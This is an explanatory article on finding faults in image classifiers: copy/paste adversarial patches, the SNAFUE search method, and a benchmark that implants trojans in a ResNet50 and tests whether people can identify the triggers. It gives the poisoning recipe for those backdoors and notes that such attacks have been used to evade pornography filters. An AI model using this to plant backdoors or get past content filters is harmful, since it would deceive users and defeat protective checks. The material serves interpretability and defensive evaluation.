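In the bee experiment, the generator's patch showed coloured balls and made a ResNet50 label bees as flies. The optimisation shaped the whole patch, and any part of it could contribute to the error, so the result doesn't show that the network treats a bee with coloured balls as a fly. A faint texture or an odd mixture of colours may cause most of the error, even though a person notices the balls. Casper and colleagues raised this objection to their own patches in 2021, asking whether the patches work through features that people can describe or through "hidden motifs".

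Using a generator makes hidden patterns less likely but doesn't rule them out. BigGAN's images contain fine detail, and unusual latents can produce textures that no photograph has. Inspecting the patch more closely won't rule out hidden patterns either, because they are patterns that people overlook.

### Pasting in a natural object

Casper and colleagues tested their interpretation by pasting a photograph of a traffic light into an image of a bee. Nobody had optimised the photograph against the network, so it was unlikely to contain the same hidden pattern as the patch, but it did contain coloured circles. If the circles matter, the photograph should also push the network's label towards "fly". The ResNet50 labelled the original image "bee" with 55% confidence, and labelled the image with the traffic light "fly" with 97% confidence.

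A copy/paste attack pastes one natural image into another to cause a particular misclassification. It is harder to make than an ordinary patch because the attacker can't adjust the pasted image. This restriction makes it a good test, since a person has to understand the network's error well enough to predict which real object will trigger it. Some people have used such attacks outside research to evade automatic filters, by inserting smaller images into pornographic ones.

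The network began with only 55% confidence in "bee", so almost any addition might have changed the label, but the size of the change suggests that the traffic light did more than tip an uncertain prediction. Before it was added, the odds favoured "bee" over "fly" by at least 55 to 45. Afterwards they favoured "fly" by at least 97 to 3, a shift by a factor of about 40 or more. Pasting an unrelated object in the same place would have helped show how much of this shift any distraction produces.

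A success like this is better evidence about the network than about the original patch. It suggests that coloured circles, or something else traffic lights share with the patch, push the network's classification of bees towards "fly", but the patch could also contain a hidden pattern. A failure would also be ambiguous, because an ordinary photograph might show the right feature too weakly to have an effect.

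### How much the hand-made examples prove

The 2021 experiments covered four pairs of classes. For each pair, Casper and colleagues generated patches that worked across images of the source class, this time without the disguise penalties. They looked for patches that resembled real objects, then pasted photographs of such objects into images of the source class. They allowed themselves ten natural patches per attack in three of the four cases. The published examples show the six source images, out of 50, in which the pasted object raised the target class's probability most.

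People therefore chose which pattern to name, which photographs to try and which results to show. The best six of 50 images show that an error can happen, but not how often it does. Casper and colleagues call their evaluation a proof of concept, which seems right.

One of the four attacks was meant to make the network classify traffic lights as flies, but its examples didn't cause that misclassification. They are also hard to interpret because the pasted object was a bee, and mistaking a bee for a fly is a fairly ordinary error. The synthetic patches for this attack looked different from those for the bee-to-fly attack, even though the target class was the same. This suggests that the useful features depend on what is already in the image.

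### Class impressions

A simpler way to find out what a network associates with "fly" is to make a class impression, an image optimised to give the highest possible score to one class. If $s_{\text{fly}}$ is the network's score for "fly" before the conversion to probabilities, the search is

$$\max_x \; s_{\text{fly}}(x).$$

It contains no source image. By contrast, the search for a patch that makes the network classify bees as flies averages over images of bees, so the patch has to work in a picture that already contains a bee.

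A made-up example shows why the answers can differ. Suppose drawing more wings adds five points to both the "fly" and "bee" scores, while coloured circles add two points to "fly" only. A class impression of "fly" will contain wings, because they raise the "fly" score most. But wings do little for a patch on a bee, since the "bee" score rises by the same amount and stays ahead. Circles add less to the "fly" score, but they can change the predicted class because they don't also raise "bee".

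Casper and colleagues made six class impressions for each class in their four pairs. They found limited evidence of traffic-light-like features in the fly impressions. The African elephant impressions were no bluer than the Indian elephant ones, although the patches had suggested that pasting a blue object beside an Indian elephant would make the network label it African. In both cases, someone using only the class impressions would probably have missed the attack suggested by conditioning on the source image.

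The comparison relies on the judgement of people who already knew which features they were looking for. Casper and colleagues adapted its method from Carter and colleagues, who compared the visual features that a network assigned to the source class with those it assigned to the target class. The comparison isn't a full test of the earlier method.

Other researchers have started from single neurons. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) describes a system that writes captions for neurons, and picks out a neuron whose caption mentions both animals and vehicles. Pasting a half-track (a military vehicle) into an image could then make the network predict "amphibian". The paper treats "amphibian" as an animal-related class, but in ImageNet it means amphibious vehicles, so the mistake may be less strange than it sounds. This approach finds whatever odd associations the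 neurons happen to have, but offers no direct way to search for an object that turns one chosen class into another.

### SNAFUE

The hand-made attacks required someone to look at patches, guess at an object and try it. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated these steps in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. Their method, SNAFUE ("search for natural adversarial features using embeddings"), looks for natural images whose embeddings resemble those of successful synthetic patches. An embedding here is the list of numbers that the target network computes for an image at one of its layers.

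The target was a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, trained on ImageNet. For a chosen source class and target class, the procedure is:

1. Make 30 synthetic patches by perturbing BigGAN's latents, and keep the ten that fool the network best.
2. Run these ten patches through the ResNet-18 and record their features just after the averaging step, near the end of the network.
3. Compare them with the same features for a large collection of natural images.
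4. Discard natural images for which the target class is among the network's ten most likely answers, and keep the 300 most similar of the rest.
5. Paste each of the 300 into all 50 validation images of the source class, at random locations, and keep the ten that raise the target's probability most.

The synthetic patches still come from an output loss. SNAFUE uses intermediate features only to find their natural counterparts.

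The collection contained general photographs, pictures of surfaces and materials, and small images from Tiny ImageNet. The images need no labels and could in principle include computer-generated textures. Casper and colleagues report 265,457 images, although the sources they list add up to about 245,000.

Matching saves a great deal of computation. Pasting every candidate into 50 source images would take about 13 million classifications for each pair of classes, whereas screening 300 candidates takes 15,000. The network computes the natural embeddings once, and every later attack can reuse them. Most of the remaining computation goes into optimising the synthetic patches.

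### Weighting and matching

Before the comparison, SNAFUE adjusts the synthetic embeddings in two ways. Let $V_{ij}$ be the value of feature $j$ for synthetic patch $i$. The first weighting reduces the influence of features that vary widely among the ten patches, since a feature that all of them share is more likely to matter. If $\mu_j$ is the mean of feature $j$ over the patches and $\sigma_j$ its standard deviation, the weight is

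$$w_j = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j}\right),$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature with the same value in every patch gets a weight of one, and a feature whose standard deviation exceeds its mean gets zero.

The second weighting is meant to favour the more successful patches. If $\delta_i$ is the average increase in the target's probability that patch $i$ causes, its weight is

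$$h_i = \frac{\delta_i - \delta_{\min}}{\delta_{\max} - \delta_{\min}},$$

so the best patch gets one and the worst gets zero.

SNAFUE then measures the cosine similarity between a natural embedding $u$ and a weighted synthetic embedding $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

It equals one when the two lists of numbers are proportional. Because the features can't be negative, it equals zero when no feature is active in both lists.

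The example below uses three synthetic patches instead of ten and three features instead of several hundred. The feature names are illustrative, since real features rarely have such clear meanings.

| | Coloured circles | Dark edges | Grass | Increase in target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patch 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Synthetic patch 2 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Synthetic patch 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
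| Feature weight | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | |
| Photograph of a traffic light | 4 | 2 | 1 | |
| Photograph of a lawn | 1 | 1 | 5 | |

Grass appears in only one synthetic patch. Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is about 3.5, so its weight is zero. Without any weighting, the lawn has a similarity of 0.88 to patch 2, because both contain a lot of grass. With the feature weights, patch 2 becomes (4, 2, 0), and the lawn's similarity to it drops to 0.26. The traffic light's similarity to the same patch is

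$$\frac{4\cdot 4 + 2\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 0}{\sqrt{21}\,\sqrt{20}} \approx 0.98.$$

The traffic light is therefore the better candidate for screening.

The success weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 remove patch 1 but have no other effect here. Halving patch 2 changes it from (4, 2, 0) to (2, 1, 0), which points in the same direction and so has the same cosine similarity to any other vector. This holds for the published formulas in general. Unless the code applies the success weights after normalising the embeddings, the weights remove the worst patch and leave the other nine equally influential.

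### Results for similar classes

Casper and colleagues first tried to reproduce all nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew of, three from each of three earlier papers. SNAFUE found successful natural patches for all nine without human involvement. Most of the features resembled those that people had identified, and some were new. This is good evidence that automated search can replace manual search, although all nine attacks were already known to be possible.

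The larger test covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each source class, the targets were the five classes that the network most often confused with it, which gave 5,000 pairs and 50,000 selected natural patches. A patch's success rate is the share of source images that the network classifies as the target with the patch, minus the share it classifies that way without the patch. Each patch measured 100 by 100 pixels in a 256 by 256 image, covering about 15% of the area, more than twice the share in the ResNet50 ablation.

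| Natural patches tested | Share with a success rate of at least 50% |
|---|---|
| All 50,000 patches for similar classes | 6.9% |
| The best patch for each of the 5,000 pairs | 19.3% |
| Control patches cut from images of the target class | 10.4% |
| 1,000 patches for clothing and traffic classes | 0.1% |

(The paper prints 19.5% for the best patches, but its count of 963 out of 5,000 gives 19.3%.)

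These rates are probably somewhat optimistic. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, and screening used all of them, so the patches appear to have been selected and tested on the same images. Testing on separate images would show how well the selected patches generalise.

The useful results are groups of patches that share an obvious feature. For example, cats made the network classify envelopes as cartons, probably because cats often sit in cartons in the training photographs. Young children made it classify tandem bicycles as tricycles. Other associations had less to do with which objects appear together in photographs. Black and white birds led to the label "killer whale", parallel lines to "spatula", and red or orange cars to "fiddler crab". Casper and colleagues attribute the errors involving cats and children to biases in the dataset, and the others to the way the network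 represents images. That division is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show what in training caused either kind of error.

A person still has to name the feature. Casper and colleagues also tried to automate this, using a captioning model and a 2022 version of ChatGPT that summarised ten captions at a time. The method worked for cats and children but missed the important colours and lines in other groups.

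### What the control does and does not show

The control used natural patches cut from the centres of target-class images, with the same screening ratio. Of these, 10.4% reached a 50% success rate, compared with 6.9% of SNAFUE's patches. If the only goal is to make the network classify an image as a carton, pasting in a piece of a carton is therefore a better choice than using a SNAFUE patch.

SNAFUE is meant to find strange associations, and it isn't strange if a network classifies an image as "carton" when part of a carton is visible. SNAFUE therefore tries to exclude patches that show part of the target, and it still reached about two thirds of the control's rate. By this rough comparison, an unrelated natural feature can be nearly as effective as a piece of the real target, at least between classes that the network already confuses.

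The experiment doesn't show whether the matching step helps. Testing that would require taking 300 random natural images for each pair, applying the same filter, screening them down to ten and comparing the results. Casper and colleagues report no such baseline. A few random images might work well simply because the classes are similar and the patches are large. If random images did as well as matched ones, the synthetic patches would have contributed nothing to the search.

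When Casper and colleagues varied SNAFUE's settings for 100 random pairs of classes, screening more natural images improved the final patches, but making anywhere from four to 64 synthetic patches gave similar results. They attribute this to redundancy, because the synthetic patches for a given pair tend to exploit the same weakness. Needing only a few reduces the computation SNAFUE needs, but the search may miss other weaknesses. The result could also mean that the synthetic patches matter less than the method assumes, and a random baseline would help to separate the two explanations.

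### Clothing and traffic

Many interesting errors involve classes that don't look alike. Casper and colleagues tested ten types of clothing as source classes and ten traffic-related objects, such as trolleybuses and street signs, as target classes. They had in mind vehicles that fail to detect pedestrians.

The synthetic patches usually succeeded on more than half of the source images, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches did. 54% of the natural patches worked on at least one source image, and 87 of the 100 pairs had such a patch. That criterion is easy to meet, because there were about 50 source images to try.

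The hidden-pattern objection may explain this gap. If the synthetic patches relied only on features people can recognise, photographs with those features should work more often. However, the patches could also contain ordinary features exaggerated to a degree that photographs seldom match. The collection may have lacked the right objects, or the matching may have missed them. Casper and colleagues conclude that either SNAFUE or copy/paste attacks in general are limited when the classes are unrelated, but the experiment isn't enough to determine which.

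### Five ways the search can fail

Casper and colleagues describe five overlapping kinds of failure in their 2023 paper. The most basic is that the image collection may lack the relevant feature. If it contains no traffic lights, for example, SNAFUE can't discover that adding one to a picture of a bee makes the network classify the bee as a fly.

SNAFUE can also miss a feature that the collection does contain, and here they had a way to check. They used a network with trojans, faults implanted in training that tie a trigger to a chosen wrong answer. Four of the triggers were small images, which they added to the natural candidates. The correct answer was then available to the search and known to the experimenters, yet SNAFUE placed the trigger among its final ten patches in only two of the four cases. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the failures matter because networks tend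 to learn trojans as unusually strong associations. (In a separate survey, people identified triggers from SNAFUE's patches about as well as from any other single method tested.)

Sometimes the natural images SNAFUE selects look like the target class, and people learn little from them even when the attack works. In an attack meant to make the network mistake hippopotamuses for Indian elephants, SNAFUE selected pictures of African elephants, which worked as patches. They had passed the filter because "Indian elephant" wasn't among the network's ten most likely classes for them.

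In other cases, such as the patches that turned damselflies into dragonflies, the ten images have no clear shared feature. They may work for different reasons, or through a common pattern that people can't see. In the second case, the original objection applies to natural images too.

Finally, the images can have too much in common. In an attack that made the network mistake a redbone for a vizsla, another reddish-brown breed of dog, several patches contained brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass. Any of these might have caused the error.

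Later work on interpreting vision models offers a way to narrow this down. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied a vision transformer, a network in which every part of an image can influence every other part. They found that a feature doesn't always respond most strongly at the part of the image that causes the response. For example, a feature they named "despair" responded most strongly on a bare patch of floor, but spilled pills elsewhere in the picture caused the response, which also required a frowning face. In a manual review of 100 features at one late layer, about 14% showed such a mismatch.

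To check their explanations, Han and colleagues started from a blank image and added parts of the original in order of estimated importance, measuring how quickly the feature's response returned. Researchers could test an ambiguous copy/paste attack in a similar way, by adding the eyes, the nose and the grass to the source image one at a time. Changes in the target's probability would show which of them mattered, alone or in combination.

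### Do synthetic and natural images activate the same features?

SNAFUE assumes that a synthetic patch and a natural image with similar late features affect the network in a similar way. *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025), which compares simulated and real images for testing AI systems, uses definitions that help to make this precise. A synthetic image $x_s$ and a real image $x_r$ can match in their outputs, or they can match internally:

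$$D\big(F^{(\ell)}(x_s),\, F^{(\ell)}(x_r)\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every chosen layer } \ell,$$

where $F^{(\ell)}$ gives the features at layer $\ell$, $D$ is a distance and $\varepsilon$ a tolerance. SNAFUE looks for a match at one layer. The two images could still differ greatly at the others.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) measured such differences for feature visualisations, a broader family of synthetic images that includes class impressions. They compared the activations that these images and natural photographs produced in Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier. On their scale, one is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, and zero is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the network, a synthetic "cat" was about as similar to real cats as a photograph of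 a flower or a pizza would be, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

A rise near the end is expected because the optimisation targeted a unit in the last layer. Synthetic images can therefore resemble natural ones most easily in their late features, which SNAFUE uses for matching. Casper and colleagues found the layer it uses more effective than the alternatives they tried, which makes sense for a search but doesn't show that a matched pair of images produce those features in the same way. The final screening keeps only natural images that raise the target's probability, so a bad match can't make an ineffective photograph look successful, though it can waste search time or hide why the synthetic patch worked.

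Geirhos and colleagues also built an extreme case of the hidden-pattern problem. They added a small circuit to a classifier so that one unit responded to feathers in photographs, but visualising that unit produced an image of a doughnut. Doing this for every unit in the last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. An ordinary network has no such circuit, but the demonstration shows that a synthetic image can be completely misleading about how a network treats natural images.

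Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, found that a classifier responds differently to photographs and generated images even when the generated images are realistic. They took photographs of scenes, used Stable Diffusion to generate counterparts containing the same objects, and compared the activations of 64 neurons late in the classifier. For neurons that had responded strongly to the photograph, the photograph produced the higher activation in up to 95.9% of pairs. That figure overstates the difference, because neurons chosen for their strong response to the photograph will tend to respond less to almost any other image. In a fairer comparison, they chose neurons whose labels matched objects in the scene, and the photograph still produced the higher activation in 66% or 74% of cases, depending on how they generated the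 counterpart.

Images can receive the same final label despite such differences. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto identified the six neurons that contributed most to each prediction and synthesised an image that activated them. If the image captured the evidence behind the prediction, the classifier should give it the original label. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 each did so for 92% of images, but a vision transformer did so for only 11%.

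For the transformer, Yamauchi and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses features as a longer list in which only a few entries are active at once. Agreement between the network's answers for the original and synthetic images rose to 99%. The cosine similarity between their full lists of class scores was only 0.44, so the network still scored the other classes quite differently.

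A second network can help expose patterns that only the first one responds to. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) compared several ways of visualising ResNet50's classes. The ResNet50 correctly classified every image produced by an older method, DeepInversion. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, recognised the intended class in only 30% of them, compared with 69% of real ImageNet photographs. The ResNet50 was evidently responding to something that CLIP didn't recognise, and many of the images were also hard for people to interpret.

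VITAL makes the distribution of features in a synthetic image match the distribution in real photographs of the class. The ResNet50 recognised 99.9% of the synthetic images, and CLIP recognised 67%. Participants in a 58-person study also found them easier to interpret than images from earlier methods. VITAL is good for showing what a network usually responds to in a class, but it is less suited to finding an unexpected object that triggers the wrong answer, because it draws each image towards features that real members of the class already contain.

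Görgün and colleagues avoided image generators because it is hard to tell which parts of a generated picture come from the network under study and which come from the generator. The same doubt applies to the coloured balls in the bee patch, which may partly reflect what BigGAN generates easily. The photograph of the traffic light didn't come from BigGAN, so its effect on the ResNet50 can't be a product of the generator.

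## Latent perturbation and generator fine-tuning compared on implanted trojans

The photograph of the traffic light changed the network's answer, but nobody knew beforehand what the ResNet50 had learned to associate with flies. Someone who saw something else in the bee patch might also have found a photograph that worked. Testing whether a method leads people to the right feature requires a network with a known fault. In their 2023 paper, Casper and colleagues made one by implanting trojans in a ResNet50, then compared nine methods by how well each method's images helped people identify the triggers.

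One of these trojans makes the network label any image that contains a small smiley face as a bullfrog. The experimenters know that the smiley face causes the error, because they trained the network to make it. They run each method with "bullfrog" as the target class, and the method succeeds if people can tell from the resulting images that the trigger is a smiley face. This check was not possible for the coloured balls.

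An ordinary test set can miss a trojan, as it can miss many real faults, because its images may not contain the trigger. The comparison therefore used methods that synthesise or search for features. Saliency tools, which highlight the pixels that influenced a decision, need an image that already shows the fault. Casper and colleagues gave 16 of these tools images that contained a trigger patch, and measured how well the highlighted area matched the patch's position. Most had trouble beating an edge detector, which uses no information about the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of an image and records how the output changes, beat it consistently.

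### How the trojans got into the network

Casper and colleagues implanted 12 trojans by fine-tuning the pretrained ResNet50 for two more passes through ImageNet's training images, after altering a small share of them. The success rates below are for validation images with the trigger present.

| Trigger | Type | Images affected | Wrong answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
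| Clownfish | Patch | Any | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any | Vizsla | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any | Ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural feature | Any | Cicada | 30.8% |
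| Apple | Natural feature | Any | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | Any | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Doughnut | Natural feature | Any | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

The researchers implanted each patch trojan by pasting a 64-by-64-pixel picture into one in every 3,000 of the 224-by-224-pixel training images and changing those images' labels. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so each trojan had roughly 430 examples. They varied the picture's colours, added noise, and blurred its edges so that the network couldn't just learn to react to a sharp-edged square.

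For the style trojans, they altered the same share of images with style transfer, which redraws one image in the colours and textures of another. For instance, a piggy bank redrawn in the style of jellybeans got the label "ruler". Such a trigger covers the whole image and has no shape of its own.

The experimenters implanted natural-feature trojans by relabelling photographs, without changing any pixels. For example, they used a pretrained detector to find photographs that already contained a fork and relabelled them as "cicada". They relabelled about one in 1,500 images for each trojan, using objects that aren't ImageNet classes. Casper and colleagues consider these trojans perhaps the most realistic, because networks learn ordinary associations, such as the one between forks and food, in much the same way.

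Four of the trojans each work only on images from one source class. To teach the network this restriction, each time the experimenters poisoned an image from the source class, they also added the trigger to an image from another class and left that image's label unchanged. The network therefore learns to classify a wallet with a green star as an orangutan, but still classify a teapot with the same star as a teapot.

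The patch and style trojans succeeded in 82% to 100% of cases, but the natural-feature trojans succeeded in only 31% to 43%, perhaps because an object in an ordinary photograph can be small or partly hidden. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points. *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the paper, reported higher success rates, with all but one of the natural-feature trojans above 50%, and an accuracy loss of less than two points.

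### Fine-tuning a generator

RFLA-Perturb, which adjusts the latents of a fixed generator, performed best of the seven existing methods compared. Casper and colleagues then built on it with two new methods. SNAFUE searches for natural counterparts, and RFLA-Gen fine-tunes the generator so that sampling from it produces a distribution of adversarial patches.

Casper and colleagues describe RFLA-Gen only in outline, but a training step must resemble one in RFLA-Perturb, with two changes. The generator produces several different patches from random input vectors, and the gradient of their average loss updates the generator's weights instead of a perturbation to its latents.

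In the notation used earlier, where $J(p)$ measures how badly a patch does on average, the gradient for the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[J(G_\theta(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\left(\frac{\partial G_\theta(z)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_p J(p)\Big|_{p = G_\theta(z)}\right].$$

RFLA-Gen uses the same pixel gradient $\nabla_p J$ as pixel optimisation and RFLA-Perturb. RFLA-Perturb gives each patch its own perturbation, so a failed run doesn't affect the other patches. In RFLA-Gen, all the patches depend on one set of weights, so an update that improves the patch from one random vector also changes the patches from every other vector. This can spread a useful texture from one patch to the rest, but it can also spread an ineffective one.

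After training, a new patch costs one pass through the generator. This makes screening cheap. Suppose, for illustration, that one patch in 100 shows the trigger clearly. With 100 independent patches, the chance of having at least one clear image is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63,$$

and with 1,000 patches it is above 0.9999. RFLA-Perturb would need ten times as much optimisation to get from 100 patches to 1,000, while RFLA-Gen would need only 900 more samples. (Someone would still have to recognise the clear image among the others, and a low loss doesn't guarantee that a person can read it.)

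Casper and colleagues don't report the loss, learning rate, batch size or number of training steps for RFLA-Gen. They also don't name the generator they fine-tuned or describe any penalty for keeping its images realistic. The comparison with RFLA-Perturb is therefore not a controlled test of changing weights against changing latents, since the methods may have differed in other ways. Poor settings could explain a poor result. Another fine-tuned generator later set a new record in a competition on the same task, as MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* reports, which gives this explanation some support.

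### Collapse

The advantage of sampling depends on the samples being different from each other, and nothing in the objective above requires this. Let $p^*$ be the best single patch that the generator could be trained to produce. Every patch has a loss of at least $J(p^*)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[J(G_\theta(z))\big] \;\ge\; J(p^*).$$

A generator that ignores $z$ and always returns $p^*$ reaches this minimum exactly. If several patches are equally good, a generator that produces all of them does no better, because the objective rewards only the quality of the patches and not their variety.

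This failure, known as collapse, also occurs in ordinary GAN training, where a generator may produce the same few convincing images repeatedly. The discriminator may then be able to use the repetition to identify generated images, because real photographs are more varied. If the fine-tuning uses only the target network's loss, there is no discriminator to discourage repetition. A generator that collapses to one patch uses a lot of computation to produce what a single RFLA-Perturb run could.

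Collapse needn't happen in practice. The pretrained generator starts out producing varied images, and a short fine-tuning run may stop before they converge. A term that rewards distance between samples would also help, for example

$$-\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z,z'}\big[d(G_\theta(z),\, G_\theta(z'))\big],$$

where $d$ measures how different two images look and $\lambda$ sets how much the difference counts. The danger is that differences in background or colour could satisfy such a term while every image shows the same object. For finding faults, the useful kind of variety is a set of patches that exploit different associations in the target network.

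Casper and colleagues don't measure how varied RFLA-Gen's output is, and the survey results can't show this either. Everyone recognised the sandwich in its images and almost nobody recognised the fork, which would be consistent with a generator that makes similar patches each time. But RFLA-Perturb, which uses separate runs, had nearly as extreme results. Separate runs can also exploit the same weakness, as they seem to have done in the SNAFUE experiments.

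### When does fine-tuning pay for itself?

Casper and colleagues report that all their experiments ran without splitting the work across several graphics processors, but they give no computing time for each method. An estimate is still possible. In the SNAFUE experiments, on the smaller ResNet-18, each synthetic patch took 64 steps, with 32 pasted copies per step. If the trojan experiments used the same number, then 100 patches from RFLA-Perturb cost

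$$100 \times 64 = 6{,}400 \text{ steps}.$$

RFLA-Gen needs $N$ steps of fine-tuning and then a little computation to generate and score each patch. Scoring requires no gradients, so a third of a step per patch is a reasonable guess. For $n$ patches, the two methods cost the same when

$$64n = N + \frac{n}{3}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \approx \frac{N}{63.7}.$$

The values of $N$ below are illustrative, since the actual number is unreported.

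| Fine-tuning steps $N$ | RFLA-Gen's cost for 100 patches | Patches at which RFLA-Gen becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,033 steps | 32 |
| 6,400 | 6,433 steps | 101 |
| 20,000 | 20,033 steps | 315 |

The experiment used 100 patches, so fine-tuning saves computation only if it takes fewer than about 6,370 steps. With 1,000 patches, the limit would be ten times as high.

The estimate assumes that a step takes the same time under both methods, which favours RFLA-Gen somewhat. Fine-tuning has to compute and store gradients for the generator's weights, usually millions of them, whereas RFLA-Perturb needs gradients only for the latents. If a fine-tuning step took twice as long, half as many steps would fit in the same time.

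The number of targets matters even more. A generator trained to produce bullfrog patches can't show what triggers "albatross", so covering the 12 trojans takes 12 generators and $12N$ training steps. RFLA-Perturb would need 76,800 steps for all 12, so the ratio between the two methods is the same as for one trojan. Fine-tuning is therefore better suited to making many patches for one error than to checking hundreds of errors quickly. A generator that takes the target class as an input, like the one in *Vax-a-Net*, could share its training across targets, although it would have more to learn.

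### The survey

For each trojan, Casper and colleagues made 100 images with each method and kept the ten with the best loss. They recruited 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one method, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. Each person could take only one survey, so nobody could learn the triggers from one method's images and recognise them in the next.

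Each question showed the images for one trojan and asked which of eight options they resembled, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The options were pictures for the patch and style trojans and words for the natural feature trojans. Casper and colleagues chose wrong options similar in colour or meaning to the right one. They also added a question with an obvious answer to identify people who weren't paying attention, and discarded those people's answers.

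The percentages below show how many people picked the right trigger.

| Trigger | Pixel patches | RFLA-Perturb | RFLA-Gen | All nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | 26 | 62 | 71 | 70 |
| Clownfish | 54 | 93 | 10 | 73 |
| Green star | 63 | 37 | 16 | 55 |
| Strawberry | 49 | 10 | 69 | 35 |
| Jaguar style | 22 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Elephant skin style | 3 | 16 | 43 | 4 |
| Jellybeans style | 33 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
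| Wood grain style | 14 | 26 | 3 | 7 |
| Fork | 90 | 98 | 1 | 88 |
| Apple | 1 | 61 | 96 | 94 |
| Sandwich | 3 | 99 | 100 | 96 |
| Doughnut | 6 | 61 | 86 | 45 |
| **Mean** | **30** | **47** | **42** | **49** |

No single method reached 50% on average, and neither did all nine together. Of the methods not in the table, SNAFUE reached 39%. TABOR, which searches for a trigger while penalising its size, reached 18%.

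The other four were feature visualisations, images that strongly activate a chosen neuron. Casper and colleagues built them in two ways. One composes the image from waves, and people shown these images did no better than chance. The other uses a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to give smooth shapes. Images made this way for the target class's own output neuron led 37% of people to the trigger, but those for neurons in the layer before it led only 24%. Casper and colleagues had chosen these earlier neurons by doubling each one's activation and keeping the ten that raised the target's score most. They suggest that a pattern across many neurons represents a trigger, so visualising neurons one at a time misses it. This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to find faults from intermediate features, although it covers only single neurons in one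 layer of one network.

The results differed greatly by type of trojan, which the averages don't show. On the four patch trojans, pixel optimisation reached 48%, about the same as RFLA-Perturb's 51% and slightly more than RFLA-Gen's 42%. The generators' advantage came entirely from the natural features, where RFLA-Perturb reached 80%, RFLA-Gen 71% and pixel optimisation 25%, almost all of it from the fork. On the style trojans, the two generator methods averaged 12% and 12.5%, which is what guessing would give.

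### Which differences are larger than sampling error

With 100 people per group, the standard error of each percentage is at most five points. The standard error of the difference between two groups is at most about seven points, so a gap of more than 14 points is unlikely to come from the choice of participants.

RFLA-Perturb and RFLA-Gen differed by more than that on eight of the 12 trojans. RFLA-Perturb did better on four of them (the clownfish, the green star, the wood grain and the fork), and RFLA-Gen did better on the other four (the strawberry, the elephant skin, the apple and the doughnut). Some of the differences were very large. On the fork, RFLA-Perturb scored 98% and RFLA-Gen scored 1%.

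RFLA-Perturb's six-point lead in the average is harder to interpret. Each average combines 12 questions, so the lead is probably too large to be explained by variation among participants, but the choice of trojans matters far more. If the 12 trojans are treated as a sample of possible faults, the difference in averages has a standard error of about 13 points, over twice the difference itself. Replacing the fork with another object could easily have put RFLA-Gen ahead. By the same calculation, even RFLA-Perturb's 17-point lead over pixel optimisation is about one and a half standard errors. The benchmark clearly shows that the methods succeed on different faults, but it is weak evidence that one of them is better.

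The survey also didn't measure how much the results vary between runs. Each method produced one set of images per trojan, and a second fine-tuning run with different random numbers might have produced a recognisable fork. This variation probably affects RFLA-Gen more than RFLA-Perturb. If RFLA-Gen had a single run per trojan, all 100 of its patches come from one trained generator, whereas RFLA-Perturb's 100 patches come from 100 searches.

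Using the better of the two methods for each trojan would give an average of 61%. The group that saw images from all nine methods reached only 49%, which isn't significantly better than RFLA-Perturb alone. This group saw the good images along with many misleading ones. With RFLA-Gen's images alone, 86% of people identified the doughnut, but with all nine methods 45% did. Casper and colleagues recommend using several tools together, and the different successes of the two RFLA methods support this, but putting all the images on one page doesn't seem to be a good way to do it.

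### What a forced choice can show

People who recognise nothing in an image still have to choose one of eight options, and their choice may not be random. TABOR's images look much like noise, yet 45% of people correctly chose jellybeans. Casper and colleagues suspect that colourful speckle looks more like jellybeans than like the other options. RFLA-Gen's 43% for elephant skin is about nine standard errors above the chance rate of 12.5% (the standard error at chance is 3.3 points), so it isn't sampling error, but it could have the same explanation. This is why Casper and colleagues conclude that no method succeeded on the style trojans, even though several scores are well above chance.

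A success is stronger evidence when the wrong options resemble the right one. For the apple, the wrong options were a bush, a bottle, lettuce, a goat, berries, clouds and shoes, so anything round and red would have narrowed the choice to the apple or the berries. For the doughnut, they were a muffin, a cake, a baguette, a cupcake, a Danish pastry, a pie and a croissant. A vague impression of baked goods wouldn't have been enough, so RFLA-Gen's 86% on that question is better evidence.

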